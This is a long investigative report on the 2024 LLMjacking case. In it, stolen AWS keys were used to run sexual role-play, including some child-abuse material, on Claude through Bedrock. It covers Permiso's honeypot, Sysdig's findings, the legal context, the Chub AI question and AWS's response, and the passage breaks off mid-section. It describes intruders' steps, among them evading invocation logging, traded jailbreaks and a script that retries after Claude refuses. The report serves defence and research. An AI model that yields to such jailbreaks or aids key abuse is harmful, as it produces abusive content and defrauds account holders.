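# The 2024 LLMjacking case: stolen AWS keys used to run sexual role-play bots on Claude

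## How a stolen AWS key lets someone else run Claude

LLMjacking is the unauthorized use of someone else's paid access to a large language model, usually through stolen credentials, so that the victim gets the bill. Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* made a well-documented case public on 3 October 2024. Permiso, a security firm, had found people using a leaked key to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account to run sexual role-play chatbots on Claude, Anthropic's language model. A small share of the conversations concerned child sexual abuse. KrebsOnSecurity (2024), the news site of the journalist Brian Krebs, reported the findings the same day. The conversations that Permiso read ran on its own account rather than a victim's, through a key that its researchers had published as bait. A link to Chub AI, a site that offers role-play characters, is suspected but unconfirmed. Chub denied any part in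 it, and Permiso wrote that it was "still not sure" whose service it had been watching.

### Bedrock, access keys and leaks

AWS rents out computing power and software over the internet. One of its services, Amazon Bedrock, lets customers' programs send prompts to language models that AWS hosts, including Claude. AWS charges for both the prompt and the reply by length, at a higher rate for the reply. One prompt and its reply together are called an invocation.

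A program that calls Bedrock has to prove which account it is acting for, and the old way to do this is with an access key. According to AWS's *Manage access keys for IAM users*, the key is a pair of codes, an identifier and a secret, and a program needs both to sign its requests. It is a long-term credential that works without a login until someone revokes it. Anyone who copies the two codes can do whatever the key's permissions allow, from anywhere, unless the account's owner has set further limits, such as which internet addresses may use the key. AWS calls users with such keys a security risk to the account, recommends temporary credentials instead, and tells customers not to write keys into their application files.

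Programmers still write keys into their code because it is quick, and then they upload the files to GitHub, where much of the world's software is stored and shared. If the repository (the project's folder there) is public, so is the key. *CloudKeys in the Air*, by Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, Unit 42, describes a campaign that automatically searched public GitHub repositories for AWS credentials. Attempts to use Permiso's bait key began within minutes.

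The supply of exposed keys has grown since. GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for passwords, keys and other secrets, counted 28.65 million new ones on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before, according to its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*. Uploads of code grew by 43%, so there were, if anything, slightly fewer new secrets per upload. But secrets for AI services rose by 81%, to about 1.28 million. Owners are also slow to cancel exposed credentials. More than 64% of those GitGuardian had confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

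Security professionals make the same mistake. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported in May that a contractor for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had kept administrative credentials for three AWS accounts in a public repository. The contractor had switched off the GitHub setting that blocks such uploads. The repository came down soon after researchers and Krebs raised the alarm, but the keys kept working for another 48 hours, according to a security consultant who had tested them. CISA said it had no indication that anyone had compromised sensitive data.

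Thieves also get keys from places other than GitHub. In a later intrusion that ended in LLMjacking, Sysdig, another security firm, traced the credentials to publicly readable AWS storage. Thieves can also break into a web server and take the keys stored there, as they did in the attack for which the term LLMjacking was coined.

### Why model access is worth stealing

For some years, the standard uses of a stolen AWS key, as Permiso lists them, were sending spam through Amazon's email service, mining cryptocurrency on rented servers, and trying to expand or secure the thief's own access. In the six months before October 2024, Bedrock became one of the first services intruders tried.

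Ian Ahl, Permiso's head of threat research, told KrebsOnSecurity that the operator charges subscribers for a chat service and hijacks someone else's account to avoid paying for their prompts. The saving is large because every message adds to the cost of running the service, while a subscription brings in the same amount each month. Long conversations cost the most. The model retains nothing from one invocation to the next, so the chat program normally resends the earlier conversation with each new message, and the account holder pays for the model to process it again.

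Besides people looking for a low price, stolen access attracts buyers whom a model provider has banned and others in countries under sanctions, according to Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024). One prompt that Sysdig recorded came from a student at a Russian university who was using Claude through stolen AWS credentials for a degree project about a chatbot. *Resource Hijacking*, an entry in AWS's public catalogue of attacks, describes intruders who trade or sell access to models on Bedrock while the account holder owes the charges. AWS's incident response team has investigated intrusions in which someone used Bedrock to consume tokens, the fragments of words by which AWS counts text. An intruder can also shut out the customer's own applications by using up the account's allowance, because AWS caps how much text an account can process per minute.

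### The three steps

Permiso divides the abuse, as it stood in 2024, into three steps.

The intruder first checks whether the account can use the model, either by sending a request and seeing whether an error comes back or by calling a function that reports the model's status. AWS's own website normally calls this function in the background when a customer looks at the list of models. Calling it leaves a trace that defenders can use. A long-lived access key has little legitimate reason to call functions meant for the website, so Permiso recommends that defenders treat such calls as a sign of theft.

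If the account doesn't have access to Claude, the intruder can request it. In 2024, Bedrock's models were off until a customer requested them, and for Claude AWS also required a form about the intended use, which asked for the organisation's name, its website and a justification. Customers filled in the form only once, so an intruder could reuse one already on file or, if there was none, write one. Sysdig's Alessandro Brucato had described the request procedure a few months earlier in *LLMjacking* (2024), calling it more of a speed bump than a barrier because approval usually came quickly.

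Intruders seem to have learned this step during the year. In the attack that Sysdig described in May they used only models that the victim had already enabled. By September Sysdig was watching them switch models on themselves, not always competently: the attempts it logged to file the use-case form came back with errors. Permiso, for its part, saw intruders file the form both by hand on the website and by program. (AWS has since turned most models on by default, in October 2025, though Claude still needs a one-time form on Bedrock's main endpoint.)

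The last step is to send prompts. Bedrock can return a reply in one block or stream it piece by piece as the model writes. Intruders mostly chose streaming, which suits a chat window, and they used Claude 3 Sonnet more than any other model. The requests are well formed and carry a valid key, so AWS answers them as it would the customer's own.

### What the account's owner can see afterwards

How much a victim can learn about all this depends on which of two records exists.

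CloudTrail, which records calls made in an AWS account, is on from the day the customer opens the account. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* explains that the record shows who made a Bedrock request, when, from which IP address and to which model. The customer can view the last 90 days of entries without any setup. The entries do not include the text of prompts or replies, though newer ones give the length of streamed replies.

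Invocation logging does record the text. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, it collects the full request and response for the calls it covers. It is off by default, and the customer has to choose where to store the logs before turning it on. A customer who enables it after discovering a theft can't use it to recover earlier conversations.

Suppose a company finds ten thousand Claude invocations on its bill that none of its staff made. With CloudTrail alone, it can identify and disable the key the intruder used, and list the IP addresses, the times and the model. It cannot tell a student's degree project from a role-play about the abuse of a child, because both leave the same kind of log entry. A company that has never used Bedrock is in the worst position, because it had no reason to set up invocation logging. AWS notes in its catalogue that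 intruders do not commonly enable it.

Many intruders also check whether invocation logging is on before they start. The tools that Brucato examined queried the logging configuration of the accounts they tested, and a widely used proxy program refused by default to use any AWS key with invocation logging on. By September 2024 Sysdig had also seen intruders delete the logging configuration, which stops the text of sessions from being recorded but leaves CloudTrail running. Sysdig could read prompts only because some intruders never check. Researchers therefore know the content of stolen sessions only from the less careful users of stolen keys, and it is hard to say how much the careful ones differ.

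### The market for role-play

About 95% of the prompts Sysdig was able to read and analyse in 2024 were role-play, and most of those conversations were sexual. English was the main language, with Korean a distant second.

This demand draws in stolen keys partly because a typical role-play program doesn't include a language model. The program stores a character, which is a written description of a person and a setting, and displays the conversation, but the user has to connect it to a model. Sysdig found that this access may be paid for, come from a free trial, or be stolen. A user who connects the program to somebody else's server may not know which.

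Anthropic trains Claude to refuse much of the material these users want, so the communities around the interfaces also trade jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce what it was trained to refuse. When Permiso's researchers searched for the jailbreaks they had logged, they found forums where people traded such prompts along with characters, instructions for building a bot, and addresses of servers offering models from several companies.

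Those servers are reverse proxies, which stand between the users and the model service. A user's program sends its prompt to the proxy, which picks a key from its pool, signs the request with it, forwards it to Bedrock or another provider, and passes the reply back. The user never sees the key, so cannot copy or resell it. The operator can manage many accounts from one place and keep using the rest of the pool when one key stops working. Running such a proxy is not illicit in itself, and a company could use the same software to keep its own paid keys off its employees' laptops. An operator who fills the pool with stolen keys can sell access to the models by subscription.

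A proxy also hides its users' identities and locations from the victim, because CloudTrail records the proxy's IP address instead of theirs. A thousand people chatting through one server can look like a single busy caller.

The trade has since become more commercial. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for model credentials. *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026) reports that one service in that research sold unlimited use for around $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a legitimate plan.

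### The first reported cases

The word "LLMjacking" comes from Sysdig, which published Brucato's account on 6 May 2024 (Krebs dates it to June). The intruders in that case stole cloud credentials from a system they had broken into, rather than finding a key on GitHub. They got in through a flaw, known since 2021, in an outdated version of Laravel, a framework for building websites. They then used the credentials to try to reach Claude on Bedrock.

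Brucato also traced the tools behind the requests and found a script that could test stolen credentials against ten AI services, including Bedrock, OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure and Google's Vertex AI. The "ten" in most summaries of the attack refers to the services this script could check, but the attack that Sysdig described in detail targeted Claude. The script checked what each credential could do and how large its quota was without running any real prompts.

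The intruders probably meant to sell the access, though this is an inference. The script referred to a reverse proxy program, and requests during the attack carried that program's signature. Brucato took this as a sign of a financial motive, but mentioned one other possibility, that someone wanted to extract the models' training data. The role-play that Sysdig logged over the following months fits resale or personal use much better than data extraction.

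Permiso first saw malicious use of Bedrock at a client on 20 February 2024, eleven weeks before Sysdig's report on the same abuse, and later saw it at several more clients. In almost every case the intruder had started from an access key exposed on GitHub, and the keys often ended up in reverse proxies. None of the clients had invocation logging turned on, even though they paid a security firm to look after their cloud accounts. Permiso could establish how the intruders got in and that they were invoking models, but without those logs neither it nor its clients could tell what the models were being used for.

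## What the bait key recorded

To find out what intruders were doing with Claude, Permiso built a honeypot, a system left open to attack so that its owner can watch the attackers. It was an AWS account with invocation logging switched on. On 25 June 2024 the researchers put an access key for the account in a file on GitHub, the same way most of their clients had exposed theirs.

### Six weeks before the surge

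Strangers tried the key on Bedrock and other AWS services within minutes. Over the next six weeks, Permiso saw actors from twelve networks trying to use Bedrock. The number of people may have differed, because one person can use several networks and many people can share one. Together they called nine Bedrock functions, including those that look up the available models, file the use-case form, request access and send prompts. Another function reads the account's logging settings, so at least one visitor could have learned that Permiso was recording everything.

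On 5 August, one actor's requests rose into the thousands. AWS cut off the account's access to Bedrock on 6 August, about 35 hours into the surge and 42 days after the first misuse of the key.

KrebsOnSecurity reported that a sex-chat service picked up and used the key within minutes, and called the whole exercise a two-day experiment. "Within minutes" fits the first attempts and "two-day" fits the surge, but Permiso's timeline puts almost six weeks between them. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*, a trade-press report from the same week, also gives a gap of about 40 days. Most of the bill came from the surge, so an ordinary victim who had read the CloudTrail entries in July could have cancelled the key before it cost much.

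Permiso doesn't explain the wait. The early visitors may only have tested the key and passed it on before the role-play operator got it. Or perhaps nobody managed to turn Claude on in the account until August.

### What the conversations contained

The logs recorded more than 75,000 successful invocations in two days, almost all of them sexual, according to Permiso. The operator relied on common jailbreaks. Permiso labels a "small percentage" of the role-play as child sexual exploitation material (CSEM), but it published no count of these invocations. It also did not explain how it sorted the prompts or treated characters whose age was unclear.

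Ian Ahl told KrebsOnSecurity that much of the traffic was harmless sexual role-play, but that a percentage was "very illegal stuff", meaning fantasies of child sexual assault and enacted rapes. The article's opening says that such chatbots "often" veer into these scenarios, which is a stronger claim than Permiso's "small percentage" supports.

The 75,000 figure counts invocations, not conversations or people. Each message a user sends is a new invocation, so someone who sends a character a hundred messages accounts for a hundred of them. If the CSEM share had been 1%, that would be 750 invocations, which could have come from hundreds of users who each tried it once or from a handful who chatted for hours.

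"Successful" presumably means that Bedrock returned a reply rather than an error, so it could include refusals. A script that Sysdig recovered from another case accounted for this by checking Claude's replies for signs of refusal and starting again when it found one. Permiso's account makes clear that Claude produced some of the abusive material, but it gives no refusal rate, so how often Claude did so is unknown.

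Claude's output was all text. Anthropic told SC Media that its models cannot make images or videos, and the difference between text and imagery matters a great deal in American law.

### How the law treats written fiction

US federal law defines child pornography as a visual depiction, so the definition doesn't cover written stories, however extreme. A story can still be criminal if it is obscene. Under the Supreme Court's 1973 decision in *Miller v. California*, a work is obscene if it meets all three of these conditions: the average person, applying community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex; it shows or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way; and, taken as a whole, it has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

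The nearest precedent is probably *United States v. Arthur* (2022), in which the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on a man who ran a website of more than 25,000 erotic stories. Many depicted the sexual abuse of children, and full access required a paid subscription. The court agreed with both sides that none of the charged material was child pornography, but it upheld his convictions for transporting five obscene stories over the internet and for running a business that dealt in obscene matter. It threw out one conviction, over a drawing it did not find patently offensive. The judges remarked that the defence had hardly contested the first two parts of the obscenity test, which makes the ruling a weaker guide to cases where the defence does contest them.

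An operator who sells such text faces more legal risk than a customer who reads it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's public guide *Obscenity*, written text can be obscene, and distributing or selling obscene matter is a crime. Possessing it in private generally is not, although receiving it through an online service can be. In the *Arthur* appeal, prosecutors went further and argued that every user of the website could face a felony charge.

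So far, courts have applied these rules to AI mainly in cases about images. In August 2026, another federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, ruled in *United States v. Anderegg*, the case of a man accused of using an image generator to make obscene pictures of children. The court upheld the dismissal of the possession charge because the Supreme Court protects the private possession of obscenity at home and has extended the harsher rule for child pornography only to images of real children. The charges of producing the pictures, distributing them and sending them to a minor were not part of the appeal and still stand. The judges expressed concern about this distinction between real and generated images but said they were not free to change it. Neither ruling deals with a chatbot that writes text for one user at a time.

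By contrast, the Department of Justice Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985), as amended to 2026, defines child sexual abuse and exploitation material to include writing whose dominant characteristic is the description, for a sexual purpose, of unlawful sexual activity with someone under 18. Making or distributing it carries up to 14 years in prison. Possessing it, or knowingly causing it to be sent to oneself, carries up to 10. The Code allows a defence for work that has a legitimate purpose, such as art or medicine, and poses no undue risk to children.

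Australian courts can convict over fiction as well. In April 2026, a judge convicted a novelist of producing, possessing and distributing child abuse material over a book whose central character is an adult who role-plays as a toddler, according to Bolza's report for the news agency AAP, *Charity worker appeals conviction over child abuse book*. The novelist received an 18-month community order and appealed immediately.

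Ahl's "very illegal" is therefore a fair description of the CSEM role-play under Canadian law, but under American law it is a prediction that a jury would find the material obscene. American law has no separate offence for written rape scenes between adults, so they would be illegal only if they met the same obscenity test. It is not known where the bait key's users lived.

### The bill

AWS charged Permiso $3,500 for the two days, mostly for the 75,000 invocations, according to KrebsOnSecurity. That is at most 4.7 cents per invocation and about $1,750 a day, or about $2,400 a day if the charge is spread over only the 35 hours of heavy traffic. Even at the lower rate, a victim who noticed nothing for a month would owe more than $50,000.

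Nearly five cents is a lot for one chat message, probably because the chat program resent the earlier conversation, the character description and the jailbreak each time. Anthropic priced Claude 3 Sonnet, the model intruders used most, at $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million tokens of output. If Bedrock charged the same and a typical reply ran to 300 tokens, or a couple of paragraphs, the reply would cost less than half a cent. The other 4.2 cents would pay for about 14,000 tokens of input, or roughly 10,000 words, with every message. This is only an estimate, since Permiso published no token counts, but even with replies of 1,000 tokens, the rest of the money would pay for more than 10,000 tokens of input.

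The figure that most often accompanies reports of LLMjacking is far larger. In May 2024 Brucato calculated what an intruder could cost a victim by running Claude 2 at full capacity all day. Claude 2 cost $0.008 per 1,000 tokens of input and $0.024 per 1,000 of output, which Brucato averaged to $0.016. AWS allowed an account 500,000 tokens a minute in each region (a region is one of the geographic areas into which AWS divides its data centres), and the calculation assumes four regions:

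(500,000 ÷ 1,000) × $0.016 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080 a day

That is 26 times Permiso's daily cost. Differences in price per token and number of tokens contribute about equally to the gap. On the estimate above, the role-play tokens cost an average of about $0.0033 per 1,000, a fifth of Brucato's $0.016. This is partly because Claude 3 Sonnet was cheaper than Claude 2, and partly because Brucato's average assumes as much output as input, whereas role-play uses mostly input, which is cheaper. At 37,500 invocations a day, Permiso's intruder would have used some 540 million tokens, about a fifth of the 2.88 billion in Brucato's worst case.

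Few accounts would reach that worst case. AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint* explains that the limits apply separately to each model in each region, and that new accounts may get lower ones. But an intruder could exceed $46,080 by using several models at once or by persuading AWS to raise the limit, which AWS says intruders sometimes try.

By September 2024 Sysdig had raised its estimate to more than $100,000 a day for victims whose intruders used Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most expensive model. Anthropic listed Opus at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, an average of $0.045 per 1,000 tokens, which comes to $129,600 at the volume in Brucato's formula. KrebsOnSecurity printed the $46,000 and $3,500 figures in the same article, but only the $3,500 is known to have been billed to anyone.

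### Sysdig's logs from the same summer

Sysdig had also been collecting LLMjackers' prompts since May 2024 and published its results on 18 September, two weeks before Permiso. It counted more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock. Most days brought hundreds, but 61,000 arrived within three hours on 11 July and another 15,000 on 24 July. The three-hour burst averaged about 340 requests a minute, some ten times the rate of Permiso's surge, though the figures are not quite comparable because Permiso counted only successful invocations. Sysdig also reported a tenfold rise in requests during July. Most of that rise must come from the two bursts, so it is poor evidence that LLMjacking in general grew tenfold.

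The content looked much like Permiso's, with about 95% of it role-play. Sysdig reports that because of this it "filtered the results" to around 4,800 prompts, and then gives the languages as 80% English and 10% Korean, with the rest in Russian, Romanian, German, Spanish and Japanese. It doesn't say what the filter removed, but 5% of 85,000 is 4,250, close enough to 4,800 to suggest that Sysdig may have removed the role-play and kept the rest. If so, the language figures cover only the prompts that weren't role-play.

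Some people also asked Claude to analyse images, including one who wanted help cheating at a puzzle. Others had it extract text from pictures, most of which were adult. One intruder had a model write a program to send requests to Claude 3 Opus continuously and save the replies to files, which looks more like collecting text in bulk than chatting.

Other users were in Russia, where sanctions and company restrictions had cut off legal access. Sysdig saw many prompts in Russian, but only the student's degree project contained enough detail to place its author in the country. Russian is widely spoken elsewhere, so this is one confirmed case and an unknown number of probable ones. Sysdig calls the student an attacker, but it also believes the prompts passed through a bot hosted outside Russia. Someone could use such a bot without stealing anything or knowing that the credentials were stolen.

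The CSEM finding, the most serious part of Permiso's report, rests on Permiso's own logs, though AWS, which received them in full, accepted that the intruders had generated content that broke its rules. Sysdig described the role-play it had logged as mostly "adult-oriented" and did not report on child sexual abuse, so its account neither supports nor contradicts the finding.

### Who is missing from the logs

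Both firms' logs leave out intruders who check for invocation logging and avoid accounts that have it on. Intruders seem to have kept making this check, since a later article published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes it as an ordinary step between validating a stolen key and using it.

People who avoid logging may have worse things to hide, but some may simply have kept a default setting. The popular proxy program refuses logged keys by default, and its stated reason is privacy. An operator who never changed that setting would be missing from both samples, whatever the customers were writing.

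A single internet address sent almost all of Permiso's 75,000 prompts, so the logs record what the customers of one service did over two days. If that service advertised sexual role-play, its customers would be expected to come for that. The logs are good evidence that such a service existed and ran on a stolen key, or on what its operator had every reason to think was one. They can't show what share of all LLMjacking is sexual, let alone what share involves children.

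Sysdig's 95% supports the first of those shares, since it comes from different accounts and different weeks. But the two samples may not be fully independent, because one internet address appears in both firms' published data. Sysdig logged it trying to file a use-case form, and Permiso lists it among the addresses behind other LLMjacking activity, separate from the role-play service. Addresses can be shared or change hands, so the match doesn't prove that the same people were involved, but the two firms may have been watching some of the same intruders. Both also watched mainly Bedrock, and Permiso's key was publicly available on GitHub. Groups that break into servers to steal credentials may have different customers.

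Both firms sell products that detect this kind of intrusion, and both reports promote them. Permiso's report lists the alerts its clients receive, and Brucato's recommends a Sysdig detection rule soon after the $46,080 calculation. This is a reason to be wary of worst-case estimates and claims about rapid growth, because a firm has the most freedom to choose its assumptions there. Permiso's count of invocations is less of a concern, because Permiso gave the complete logs to AWS and Anthropic before publishing, and either company could have caught an inflated number.

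## Who ran the role-play service

Permiso started with the single internet address that almost all the prompts came from. The address belonged to a hosting company's network and appeared to be in Moldova. It hosted no public website or other service that might have revealed a name, and Permiso could not identify the operator from it. Anyone can rent a server abroad, so the location is weak evidence of where the operator lived.

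The other technical traces were no more useful for identifying the operator. The program signatures in the logs came from common programming libraries, and Permiso had seen the same ones in other LLMjacking cases. The intruder often entered a Brazilian company website on the form requesting access to Claude, but anyone could have typed it in. The Moldovan address also appears in Permiso's separate list of addresses behind other LLMjacking activity. The same server may have used other victims' keys too, or Permiso may simply have listed the address twice.

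### The character names

Permiso then turned to the prompts. The jailbreaks in them led only to forums with too many users to single anyone out. Permiso also looked for the characters' names on many role-play services, and found almost every name it searched for on one of them, Chub AI. It called the link "compelling, yet circumstantial".

KrebsOnSecurity reported that almost every name in the captured prompts could be found at Chub, but Permiso's claim covers only the names it searched for. Permiso didn't publish how many names it searched for or how often they turned up on other sites. The second number matters more, because a match is evidence against Chub only to the extent that it is more likely if Chub ran the service than if someone else did, and a large enough collection will have a match for almost any common first name. Comparing the full character descriptions would have been a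 better test, but even an exact match would only show where a character was published, because anyone can paste a description into another program.

### What Chub AI is

Chub lets users create, share and chat with characters on its website or mobile app. Fortune magazine profiled Chub in January 2024, and KrebsOnSecurity drew on that profile. The founder, known only as "Lore", told Fortune that the aim was to help people evade content restrictions on AI platforms, and that the site was making more than $1 million a year. Fortune called Chub a virtual brothel and reported more than 500 scenarios of what it described as child pornographic role-play.

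Users could register for free, but after a few minutes of chatting they saw a prompt to buy a subscription, which started at $5 a month. A banner on the homepage advertised "unmetered access to uncensored alternatives" to people banned by OpenAI.

Permiso was charged 4.7 cents per message. At that rate, $5 would buy about a hundred messages, which a keen user could send in an evening. A site with those prices could hardly afford to buy Claude for its subscribers, so it would need cheaper models or somebody else's account. The banner's wording fits cheaper models better, though a site selling stolen access to Claude might have used the same words.

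### The missing category

In late September 2024, about a week before the story came out, Chub removed its "Not Safe for Life" (NSFL) category, a label for content disturbing enough to cause lasting distress. Permiso wrote that many of the characters under this label had been associated with child sexual exploitation. Chub's statistics page still showed 3,006 characters with the label and 2,113 users following it. Archived copies of the site seem to have disappeared from the Wayback Machine, a public web archive.

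The category disappeared soon after KrebsOnSecurity began reporting the story, according to the site. Permiso says the removal came after it had privately informed some of the affected parties. Neither account makes clear when Chub learned of the investigation, but the timing suggests somebody there knew or guessed that publicity was coming. An operator using stolen keys would have had a reason to remove the category, but so would a business that had stolen nothing and was about to appear in an article about child abuse role-play.

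The removal is better evidence of what Chub was willing to host than of whose models it used. Even on hosting, the 3,006 figure is hard to interpret, because the label covered disturbing material of every kind and nobody has published how much of it involved children. The removal also made Permiso's work harder to check, since outsiders can no longer look up the logged names in that part of the catalogue.

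### Chub's reply

Chub replied by email on the day of publication, and KrebsOnSecurity added the statement to its article that afternoon. The company said it only hosted the characters. "Our own LLMs run on our own infrastructure," it wrote. It added that people carrying out such attacks could use any number of interfaces that let users connect to outside models with their own keys. It denied taking part in, enabling or condoning anything illegal.

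Read strictly, the quoted sentence covers only Chub's own models and doesn't rule out that the site also offered other companies' models. The broader claim that all the models Chub uses run on its own infrastructure comes from Krebs's paraphrase. It is also unclear from the statement whether Chub's own chat page was one of the interfaces that accept a user's key. If it was, a user could have chatted with a Chub character using a stolen key that the company had neither taken nor supplied.

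Evidence from Australia later gave the reply some support. In October 2025 the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, sent legal notices to Chub and three other AI companion companies, asking how they protected children. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, published in March 2026, summarises their answers for July to September 2025. Chub reported that all its models were "community fine-tuned", meaning that members of an open platform had adapted them and shared them publicly. Claude is not a model of this kind. Chub also reported that it had further adapted 56% of its models itself. It said it had added no new training data since 2023, which implies that it was already adapting its own models before Permiso planted the bait key.

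These answers describe Chub a year after the bait key, and eSafety did not check them independently. They still carry some weight, because eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices* explains that the notices are enforceable and backed by civil penalties. A site that runs its own models can also use stolen access to a better one.

Chub also told the regulator that it had no dedicated safety staff. It said it screened users' prompts for child sexual exploitation on only 56% of its models, using a list of banned words and phrases, and didn't check the models' replies. Its terms of service prohibited generating child sexual exploitation material. It counted 47 confirmed reports of such material in the three months and said all of them were about drawings.

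According to eSafety's findings, Chub withdrew from Australia by blocking users there on 1 October 2025, before eSafety gave the notices on 16 October. eSafety still presents the withdrawal as a result of the notice process, and it may have contacted Chub earlier. Before the block, Australians who searched for certain characters saw a message saying that the law restricted some content in their country and advising them to use a VPN, which can make a user appear to be somewhere else.

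eSafety's findings contain nothing about stolen keys, and no regulator, court or news organisation is known to have tied Chub to them since Permiso's report.

### Chub, another paid service or a shared proxy

If Chub ran the service, that would explain the character names, and its flat fee would give it a motive. But it would also mean that a company with its own models was secretly sending traffic to Claude. The traffic volume is inconclusive. If Chub earned $1 million a year entirely from $5 monthly subscriptions, it had about 16,700 subscribers, and the bait key's 37,500 invocations a day would be just over two messages per subscriber. That looks low for the whole site, but a proxy can spread its traffic over many keys.

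A separate paid service could have copied its characters from Chub, and the names would match just as well. This possibility is closest to the subscription service Ian Ahl described. That business model is plausible, but the logs contain prompts and replies, and nothing Permiso published from them shows that anyone paid.

The users could also have been hobbyists sharing a proxy, each running a chat program on their own computer with characters downloaded or copied from Chub. That would also explain the single address. Such a group could have produced the traffic. The 75,000 invocations over 35 hours average about 36 a minute, so if each person sent one message a minute, about 36 people were chatting at a time. Keys stolen from Permiso's clients had often ended up in such proxies.

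A shared proxy is the explanation of the published evidence that requires the fewest assumptions, because it involves neither a secret arrangement at Chub nor a website that nobody has found. But Permiso read the prompts and was confident that they came from a role-play service. It may have seen signs of one that it did not publish.

The prompts might reveal a lot about who ran the service. A commercial site would probably use the same instructions and jailbreak in every conversation, while hobbyists would use many different ones. Permiso, AWS and Anthropic all have the full logs and could check. If the logs contained a character that its creator had kept private on Chub, that would be much stronger evidence pointing to Chub than any number of public characters' names.

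Permiso cannot access other records that might help identify the operator. The hosting company may know who paid for the Moldovan server. A log of incoming connections, if one survives, would show whether the messages came from Chub's servers, another website or many separate home connections. Chub's network records and bills for August 2024 could support or contradict its denial, and a payment processor's records could show whether anyone was selling subscriptions.

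During the surge, a researcher could also have tested for a link to Chub by opening an account there, sending a character a made-up phrase, and looking for that phrase in the bait account's logs. Permiso doesn't report trying this, and it was no longer possible once AWS cut off the bait account.

### What a lawsuit could find out

In late July 2024, days before the surge on Permiso's key, Microsoft discovered a similar problem. Someone was using its customers' keys to make prohibited content with the Azure OpenAI Service, which gives customers access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft sued ten unnamed defendants in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024. The complaint stayed under seal until January, according to the law firm Akin Gump's note *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. The court let Microsoft seize a website that the company called instrumental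 to the scheme.

The suit also let Microsoft use discovery, the procedure for obtaining evidence from others in a lawsuit, including companies that hold records about an anonymous defendant. On 27 February 2025, Microsoft filed its proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025), which names four people who appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft credits "investigation and discovery" for several of the identifications but doesn't say what each contributed.

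The seizure had also set members of the group against each other. Microsoft's public account of the case, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, describes people in the group's online channels guessing at the defendants' identities and publishing personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Some suspected members emailed the lawyers to blame others. One alleged that a single proxy had more than 3,500 users and ran on stolen keys, and that its operators lied about donations. If that is true, a shared proxy can be a large operation, and one that takes donations is hard to distinguish from a paid service.

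Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139 and divides it into people who created the tools, people who supplied them to others, often at several price levels, and people who used them. It alleges that the group used stolen keys to make thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. Microsoft says publicly that the group collected exposed credentials from public sources, but says in its complaint that the precise manner of the thefts is unknown.

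The case overlaps with Permiso's only in the proxy program that Permiso saw most often in its clients' cases. Microsoft alleges that three of the four named defendants had their own versions of it, and that two of these versions worked with several companies' AI services. But the program's code is public, so using it doesn't show that someone ran the Moldovan server. The complaint is about images, not role-play on Claude, and Chub is not a defendant.

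Microsoft's allegations appear to remain untested in court. The company dropped its claims against a fifth person, in Illinois, to avoid complications if criminal proceedings followed, but kept the right to bring them again. It also said it was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement in the United States and abroad. Law360's case entry, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), shows no outcome, and no final judgment has been found. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's cases that runs to June 2026, mentions arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt in two other cases, but only the seizure of domains for Storm-2139.

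## How AWS and Anthropic responded

AWS stopped the abuse of the bait key in August 2024 and tightened its treatment of leaked keys in October, but its public statements conceded very little. It told Permiso that Bedrock was "working as designed" and that customers did not need to take any action. It also told KrebsOnSecurity that "no customers were put at risk", and that the researchers had broken basic security rules by publishing a key and then "opted not to take action" when AWS warned them.

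### AWS's statements and the record

Most of what AWS said about the experiment is accurate and matches Permiso's own timeline. On 25 June, the day the key went up on GitHub, AWS's automated systems found it, opened a support case and emailed Permiso with suggested steps. They found it again on 1 August, and AWS attached its quarantine policy, which blocks certain actions by keys it believes are exposed or stolen. On 6 August AWS restricted the whole account, which ended the abuse.

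A customer who acted on the June email would have lost almost nothing, so AWS can fairly say that its warning was enough for anyone who read it. But many customers don't act. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* reports that 88% of 10,616 leaked keys tested in August 2026 still worked. Of those, 112 carried a version of the quarantine policy that AWS stopped applying in 2023, so their owners had ignored AWS's notices for about three years or more. Permiso left its key alone on purpose, but its test still fairly represents what happens when an ordinary customer neglects the warnings.

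AWS's claim about risk is true of the experiment, since Permiso used its own account and nobody else was billed. But it leaves out Permiso's clients, whose accounts intruders had been using to run models since February. Someone who read only AWS's statement could conclude that researchers had staged the whole problem.

AWS's security team told Permiso on 9 September that the activity did not involve a vulnerability in Bedrock. The intruder had a valid key, and AWS's systems accepted it as designed. The weakness was in the design of the quarantine for exposed keys, which in August didn't cover Bedrock at all. The surge began four days after AWS had marked the key as exposed and restricted it. When AWS explained the restrictions to KrebsOnSecurity, it said, for example, that a flagged key can't create or modify authorised accounts or start new cloud resources. Neither restriction stops an intruder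 from sending prompts.

AWS also said it had identified the exposure "quickly and automatically". It did, but according to Permiso's timeline, AWS sent only a notice in June and did not quarantine the key for another 37 days. Neither company has explained the delay.

### The change of 2 October 2024

AWS attaches the quarantine policy to the user a key belongs to, then refuses the listed actions regardless of that user's other permissions. It leaves the key itself working because the customer's own programs may depend on it. According to its description, the policy is meant to limit fraudulent charges "while not impacting the existing resources". AWS gave much the same reason in an August 2026 statement to Infosecurity Magazine for *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys*.

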